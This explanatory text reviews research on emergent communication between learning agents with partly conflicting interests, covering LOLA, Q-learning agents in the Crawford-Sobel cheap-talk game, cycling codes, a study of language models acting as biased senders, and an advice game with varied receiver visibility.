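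This simple chase could continue at any bias, since each agent always has a better reply to the other's last move, so it does not explain why the trained agents stopped communicating at around 120°. It might matter that in real training both networks change gradually and at the same time, and the sender keeps trying symbols at random. Random changes in strategy eliminated communication at C = 0 in Martínez and Godfrey-Smith's simulations, but nobody has shown that the same thing happened here. The Crawford-Sobel theorem does not explain the result either, because it applies to a game played on a line segment, which has ends, and this game is played on a circle.

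### Learners that anticipate each other

An earlier version of the work, *Selfish Emergent Communication*, also tried a learning method designed for agents that affect each other's training. The method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. An ordinary learner treats the other agent as fixed and asks how a small change in its own behaviour would alter its loss. If θ₁ stands for the settings of the first agent's network and θ₂ for those of the second, the ordinary update is

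θ₁ ← θ₁ − α ∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂),

where L₁ is the first agent's loss, ∇₁L₁ is the direction in which changing θ₁ raises that loss fastest, and α is the size of the step. A LOLA learner instead considers its loss after the other agent's next update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ − α ∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ − η ∇₂L₂(θ₁, θ₂)).

The extra term is the step that the second agent is about to take, with step size η, to reduce its own loss, L₂. That step depends on θ₁, so the first agent can account for how its own behaviour will change what the second learns.

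According to the earlier paper, LOLA made communication more stable and improved the agents' performance, especially when the game was more competitive. The turning code may explain why. An ordinary receiver moves its answer towards its own target as though the sender will keep using the same arcs. The sender then redraws the arcs, which removes much of the receiver's advantage. A receiver that anticipates this response has less to gain from moving so far, and may keep its answer nearer to a compromise. This is only a possible mechanism, and testing it would require tracking the receiver's answers during training.

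In its basic form, LOLA requires each learner to have access to the other agent's network parameters and loss. Self-interested agents built by different developers would not normally have this access, though a learner can try to estimate the other's parameters from its behaviour.

The earlier paper states that selfish communication naturally occurs in situations that are more cooperative than competitive, meaning biases below 90° on this scale. The 2021 version leaves LOLA out of its main conclusions and emphasises that standard algorithms are enough for partial conflict. The two claims are compatible because ordinary learners can communicate at moderate biases, while LOLA learners do better at higher ones.

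The earlier paper also concluded that discrete messages work better than continuous ones for cooperative communication. The later test with the logarithm of the variance weakens that conclusion, because much of the trouble with continuous messages came from one design choice.

LOLA learners and ordinary learners faced the same biases and losses, and so had the same common interest, but their outcomes differed most where the conflict was strongest. Part of the decline with ordinary learners must therefore come from how they learn, and a different learning method could give a flatter curve over the same range of biases.

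## Q-learning agents in the Crawford-Sobel game

The circle game has no ends, so its results cannot show whether learning agents reach the limits that Crawford and Sobel calculated. Two groups of economists used Q-learning to train agents on a version of the original game, with states on a line from 0 to 1, where researchers can work out the best equilibrium for every bias. In one study, both agents learned, and they settled on a code that carried roughly as much information as the best equilibrium. In the other, only the sender learned, and the code kept changing while both players did better than in any equilibrium.

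### How a Q-learning sender chooses its messages

A Q-learning sender keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each message. Each cell, written Q(x, m), holds the payoff that the sender currently expects from sending message m in state x. The numbers are arbitrary at first. After each round, the sender updates only the cell it has just used:

new Q(x, m) = (1 − α) × old Q(x, m) + α × payoff

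The learning rate α sets how much a single round changes the estimate. Q-learning usually adds a term for future rewards, but both groups left it out because the agents' current actions don't affect the next state in this game.

Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the state is 0.3, so the sender wants the receiver to choose 0.4. It sends message C, for which its estimate is −0.050, and the receiver chooses 0.5. The payoff is −(0.5 − 0.4)² = −0.010. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is

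0.9 × (−0.050) + 0.1 × (−0.010) = −0.046.

A sender that always chose the message with the highest estimate might never discover that another message had become better. It therefore explores, usually by the softmax rule, which makes the probability of sending m in state x proportional to

exp(Q(x, m) / τ).

The temperature τ controls how much the sender explores. Suppose message D still has an estimate of −0.050. At a temperature of 1, the sender is only 1.004 times as likely to send C as D, so its choice between them is almost random. At 0.01 it is 1.5 times as likely to send C, and at 0.001 about 55 times.

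### Two learners that settled on a code

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, gave both agents tables of this kind in a game with 21 evenly spaced states, 21 messages and 41 possible acts. They tested 51 biases from 0 to 0.5 and trained 1,000 pairs of agents at each one. The temperature started at 1 and fell by 0.001 per cent every round, so the agents gradually stopped exploring. A run ended when neither agent's strategy had changed noticeably for 10,000 rounds.

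Informativeness here is I(S;M) / H(S), the share of the uncertainty about the state that the messages remove. It fell as the bias rose, from close to the theoretical maximum at very low biases, where honesty is an equilibrium, to close to zero at high biases, where babbling is the only equilibrium. At intermediate biases, the agents tended to exchange somewhat more information than the most informative equilibrium allows.

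On this grid, communication should end at a bias of 0.2625. In the last informative code possible as the bias increases, the sender uses one message for state 0 and another for the other 20 states. The receiver responds to these messages with 0 and 0.525, and once the bias exceeds half of 0.525, a sender in state 0 prefers the higher response. The predicted information is therefore zero for nearly half of the biases tested.

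The extra information at intermediate biases seems to come from incomplete learning. At a bias of about 0.2, receivers could have raised their payoff by about 10 per cent on average by responding optimally to the sender's code. Condorelli and Furlan also tried 100 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule. Agents that explored longer ended closer to the best equilibrium, while those that explored less made larger mistakes and communicated too much. Cai and Wang's participants also overcommunicated, but they could start from a truthful reading of each message.

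Groups of agents could also develop a shared code. When Condorelli and Furlan matched ten senders with ten receivers at random in each round, all the senders learned the same code and the receivers interpreted it in nearly the same way. This took about ten times as many rounds as training a single pair.

In one variation, where low states were more common than high ones, receivers earned less than they would have by ignoring the messages. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation for this.

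### A smaller grid and a weaker claim

The 2023 version concludes that communication takes place "to the largest extent predicted by Nash equilibrium". In their June 2024 revision, Condorelli and Furlan use six states, 11 acts and 101 biases from 0 to 0.5, again with 1,000 runs at each bias. Informativeness still falls as the bias grows, but at biases between 0.1 and 0.3 they report that it matches either the best or the second-best equilibrium.

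With so few states, those two equilibria can differ greatly. Up to a bias of 0.1, complete honesty is an equilibrium and carries 2.58 bits. Above that, the sender has to group neighbouring states under one message, and each group must contain more states than the one below it. The table gives the two best codes for each range of bias, counting only codes in which the sender always uses the same message for a given state.

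| Bias | Best code (states per message) | Bits | Second-best code | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.46 | 2, 4 | 0.92 |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 2, 4 | 0.92 | 1, 5 | 0.65 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 1, 5 | 0.65 | 6 (babbling) | 0 |

At a bias of 0.25, "the best or the second best" equilibrium can therefore mean either some communication or none. The revised claim still supports the conclusion that information declines as bias grows, but it is weaker evidence that learning agents find the most informative equilibrium.

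The smaller grid may partly explain the change. In the 2023 version, agents stayed closer to the theory with six states than with 21 or 41, because they tried each cell of a small table more often.

### A receiver that always knows the code

*The Algorithmic Advantage* studies a Q-learning sender whose receiver doesn't have to learn, because it knows the sender's current strategy in every round and chooses the average state given the message. One motivating case is a rental platform such as Airbnb that suggests prices to many hosts, none of whom can influence the algorithm alone. The simulations also use 21 states, but the sender never stops exploring. Its temperature levels off at 0.0001, and in one round in 1,000 it picks a message completely at random.

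When the agents' interests are identical, babbling doesn't last. Suppose the messages mean nothing, so the receiver always chooses 0.5. By chance, the sender's estimate of the payoff from message A rises slightly in state 0.2, so it sends A a little more often in that state. The receiver's answer to A drops just below 0.5. This makes A more attractive in low states and less attractive in high ones, so A comes to signal a low state, and the receiver lowers its answer further.

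With 21 states, the paper proves that any stable outcome achieves at least 98 per cent of the payoff gain that complete honesty would bring. In the worst stable code, state 0.5 has a message to itself, and the states on each side of it form groups of one, two, three and four, with the largest at the ends. Neighbouring groups cannot differ in size by more than one state, because otherwise a sender at the edge of the larger group would switch to the smaller group's message.

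This worst-case code carries 2.99 of a possible 4.39 bits of information about the state, or 68 per cent, leaving an average of 1.41 bits of uncertainty. The payoff is still 98 per cent because the loss is squared, so confusing two neighbouring states lowers the payoff very little.

The researchers chose payoff over mutual information because some information is useless to both players. Suppose the sender uses one message for states 0 and 1 and another for the 19 states between them. The average state is 0.5 either way, so the receiver takes the same action after both messages, and neither player gains from the 0.45 bits they carry.

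### How exploration prevents complete honesty

None of the 1,000 runs that started from babbling or the 1,000 that started from complete honesty ended in complete honesty, even though it would have earned both players the most. The runs that started from babbling ended with 98.0 to 99.5 per cent of the possible gain, and those that started from complete honesty ended with 98.5 to 99.7 per cent.

Exploration explains why honesty breaks down. Suppose the sender has a separate message for each state but picks one at random in a fifth of all rounds. The receiver cannot tell which messages are random. When it reads the message for state 0.1, there is an 80 per cent chance that the message is deliberate, and otherwise every state is equally likely. It therefore chooses

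0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

By the same calculation, the receiver answers the message for state 0 with 0.10. A sender in state 0.1 therefore gets exactly the act it wants by reporting 0. As senders learn to exaggerate in this way, they start sending the same message for groups of states near the ends of the scale.

Random messages in one round in 1,000 are too rare to have this effect. Even in state 0.05, where the incentive to exaggerate is strongest, the sender would gain from exaggerating only if more than about 5 per cent of its messages were random. The groups therefore probably form early in training, when the sender explores heavily, and persist because they are also an equilibrium when it explores very little. When the researchers lowered the temperature very slowly, the sender nearly always abandoned these groups and learned to be completely honest.

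### Why no code survives a bias

On a grid of K states, a bias changes the sender's incentives only if it exceeds half the distance between neighbouring states:

b > 1 / (2(K − 1))

With 21 states, this threshold is 0.025. *The Algorithmic Advantage* proves that above it, learning will not settle on any equilibrium as long as the sender keeps exploring a little. The paper also proves that learning can settle only close to an equilibrium, so the code must keep changing.

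At a bias of 0.1, for example, the best equilibrium divides the states into groups of 1, 7 and 13, and the receiver answers their messages with 0, 0.2 and 0.7. The equilibrium leaves the other 18 messages unused, but the sender still tries each of them occasionally, equally often in every state, so the receiver answers them with 0.5. A sender in state 0.4 wants exactly 0.5, but its usual message gets it 0.7, so it learns to use one of the spare messages and the equilibrium breaks down.

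The sender could use every message by spreading each group of states over several messages, but this would also be unstable. If one of these messages came slightly more often from the lower states in its group, the receiver would lower its answer to that message, and the difference between the messages would grow, as it does when babbling breaks down.

In the simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, every run ended in a cycle. States above a cutoff shared one or more messages, and this part of the code stayed fixed. Below the cutoff, the code was close to complete honesty at any given time but kept changing. With a bias of 0.1, the cycle works roughly like this:

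1. Each state below the cutoff has its own message. A sender in state 0.1 wants 0.2, so it learns to send the message for state 0.2.
2. That message now comes from both states, so the receiver lowers its answer to 0.15. A sender in state 0.2, which wants 0.3, moves on to the message of a higher state.
3. As senders move up, the message that the lowest state used to send falls out of use. It now appears only through random exploration, so the receiver's answer to it drifts towards 0.5.
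4. A sender in a state near 0.4 finds that this message gets it about what it wants, and adopts it. The message now identifies a state near the middle, and senders in lower states begin to imitate it.

The paper compares this pattern to an escalator. Each message gradually comes to stand for lower states, drops out at the bottom and returns near the middle. The cycle continues because each agent's adjustment gives the other a reason to adjust, as in evolved populations with reversed preferences.

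### Payoffs above the best equilibrium

At both biases, the changing code gave both players a higher average payoff than the best equilibrium. The researchers report the difference as

(simulated payoff − best equilibrium payoff) / |best equilibrium payoff|,

which they plot without listing the values. The table shows how much room there was for improvement. It gives the average losses on the 21-state grid, and the simulated losses lie between the last two columns.

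| Bias | Player | Loss with no information | Loss in the best equilibrium | Loss with complete honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Receiver | 0.092 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0.1 | Sender | 0.102 | 0.035 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | Receiver | 0.092 | 0.058 | 0 |
| 0.2 | Sender | 0.132 | 0.098 | 0.040 |

As with the engineer and the officer, the sender's loss always exceeds the receiver's by b². Both players therefore gain equally from a more informative code, and neither can do worse than without communication, so the sender cannot manipulate this receiver. Condorelli and Furlan found that manipulation can happen when receivers have to learn.

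The players can do better than in any equilibrium because the sender can always gain by changing its message. It keeps exaggerating and the receiver keeps correcting for it, so each exaggeration helps the sender only briefly. In the lower part of the scale, nearly all of the information still reaches the receiver.

Reducing exploration slowly helped when the players' interests were identical but lowered the sender's payoff when they differed. The receiver must have lost just as much, since the two players' losses rise and fall together here. Developers who don't know whether a bias exists therefore cannot choose an exploration schedule that works well in both cases.

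### Whether information falls, and whether it stays under the ceiling

Condorelli and Furlan provide direct evidence that agents communicate less information as the bias grows, because they measured mutual information at many closely spaced biases in agents that started without a shared code.

*The Algorithmic Advantage* does not settle whether learned protocols carry information in proportion to the agents' common interest. It reports payoffs at only two biases above zero and compares them with a benchmark that also falls as the bias rises. The losses in its table imply that the sender's messages gave the receiver more than 73 per cent of the possible gain at a bias of 0.1 and more than 37 per cent at 0.2. These lower bounds are consistent with a clear decline, such as from 95 to 60 per cent, or with no decline, such as 90 per cent at both biases.

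In Condorelli and Furlan's 2023 results, the agents often communicated somewhat more information than any equilibrium allows, but in the revised results they communicated the equilibrium maximum or one step less. The changing code almost certainly exceeds this maximum, because it nearly identifies each state below the cutoff and so must carry far more than the 1.17 bits of the best equilibrium at a bias of 0.1. The payoffs alone do not prove this. A code that split the 21 states into groups of 10 and 11 would give the receiver a smaller loss than that equilibrium (0.023 instead of 0.025) while carrying only 1.00 bits.

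Garrido-Merchán's hard limit therefore doesn't hold for learners that never settle. This is not evidence against the milder claim that more common interest brings more information, because information could still decline steadily as the bias grows while staying above the limit.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies use the same payoffs and, in their main 2023 and 2026 experiments, the same 21 states. They differ in several other ways.

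| | Both agents learn (2023) | Only the sender learns (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | Learns from its own payoffs | Knows the sender's current strategy |
| Receiver's choices | 41 acts | Any number |
| Exploration | Fades towards zero | Continues at a low level |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Result with a bias | Settles near an equilibrium | Keeps cycling |

Continuing exploration is one likely cause. In the 2026 study, the sender keeps trying unused messages and the receiver keeps answering them with 0.5, which breaks up every equilibrium. In the 2023 study, exploration fades, so the sender stops trying unused messages and the receiver stops updating its answers to them. A code can then last even if further exploration would have broken it up.

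The receiver's knowledge may matter just as much. A receiver that always knows the current code can follow it however quickly it changes, while one that learns from its own payoffs will sometimes act on a code the sender has abandoned. The 2026 paper extends its theorems to receivers that learn much faster than the sender, but not to those that learn at a similar speed. The researchers suspect that a receiver slower than the sender would make communication less informative and might even reduce it to babbling.

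No experiment separates these causes. Condorelli and Furlan varied the learning rate and how quickly exploration faded, but both agents always learned and exploration always died out. The 2026 researchers varied how quickly the temperature fell, but always with an informed receiver. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to test each type of receiver with each type of exploration and keep everything else the same.

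The studies do agree that, when interests conflict, longer exploration reduces how much agents communicate at a given bias. Condorelli and Furlan's agents came closer to the best equilibrium and exceeded its level of communication by less. In the 2026 study, the sender's payoff fell, which means its messages conveyed less useful information.

### Language models as biased senders

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight language models the sender's role in the same game, and the models revealed far more than any equilibrium allows. At biases of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, their messages removed on average 96, 91, 85 and 82 per cent of the uncertainty about the state, compared with 53, 33, 22 and 18 per cent in the best equilibrium. These averages exclude one model that often ignored the required format. The models usually stated the true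 number plus their bias, so a receiver could recover the true number by subtracting the bias. Whether the instructions emphasised honesty or the sender's own payoff made almost no difference. When the researchers told the models how many intervals the best equilibrium has, those designed for step-by-step reasoning named a correct interval in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, so they could be strategically vague when prompted. But the models already knew what numbers mean and did not learn from repeated play, so the results don't show how much information a code learned from scratch would carry.

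### When the receiver can see for itself

In all of these games, the receiver learns about the state only from the sender. The apple-and-diamond experiment in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* also varied how much the receiver could see for itself. The receiver moved around a 10-by-10 grid, seeing about 10 per cent of it in one condition and about 50 per cent in the other. The sender saw everything and recommended a move at each step.

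The sender committed to a policy before each episode, so this was not cheap talk. It chose a probability p of recommending the move best for the receiver, and otherwise recommended the move best for itself. The researchers supplied both sets of recommendations, so the sender only had to learn which p brought it the most reward. The receiver learned when to follow the advice. The table gives the receiver's average reward.

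| Angle between the agents' rewards | Receiver sees about 10% | Receiver sees about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No sender | −20.8 | 11.7 |
| 0° | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| 45° | 33.2 | 46.6 |
| 60° | 11.0 | 43.3 |
| 90° | −6.3 | 35.3 |
| 180° | −6.2 | 31.8 |

At every angle above zero, the receiver did better when it could see more. When the receiver saw little, the sender usually chose p = 0 and gave only self-serving advice. The sender gave more advice in the receiver's interest when the receiver saw more, at least at angles below 90°.

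The paper explains this with a simple condition. Let V₁ be the receiver's reward from following advice meant to help it, V₂ its reward from following self-serving advice, and U₀ its reward on its own. The receiver should follow the sender only if

p V₁ + (1 − p) V₂ ≥ U₀.

A receiver that sees little has a low U₀, so even self-serving advice is better than none. U₀ rises as the receiver sees more, and the sender may then have to offer better advice for the receiver to keep using it.

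The senders were more helpful than this condition requires. At 60°, mostly self-serving advice earned the short-sighted receiver 11.0, almost as much as the other receiver earned on its own. By the formula, the sender could have kept the other receiver's attention with almost no helpful advice, but that receiver earned 43.3. One possible reason is that it decided at each step whether to follow the advice, so it could ignore a bad recommendation whenever it saw an apple.

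A better outcome without communication therefore had opposite effects in the two games. In the negotiation game, agent A did well without communicating and hid its proposals. In the Crawford-Sobel game, the receiver could manage without the sender, which gave the sender a reason to be more useful. In both games, the quality of communication changed while the agents' preferences stayed the same.

The researchers also let the sender take a share of the receiver's reward in exchange for advice, so the sender gained when the receiver collected apples. At 60° with poor visibility, this raised the receiver's haul from 31 apples per episode to 46. The receiver's reward still fell from 11.0 to 3.8, because the sender took most of the reward from the apples.
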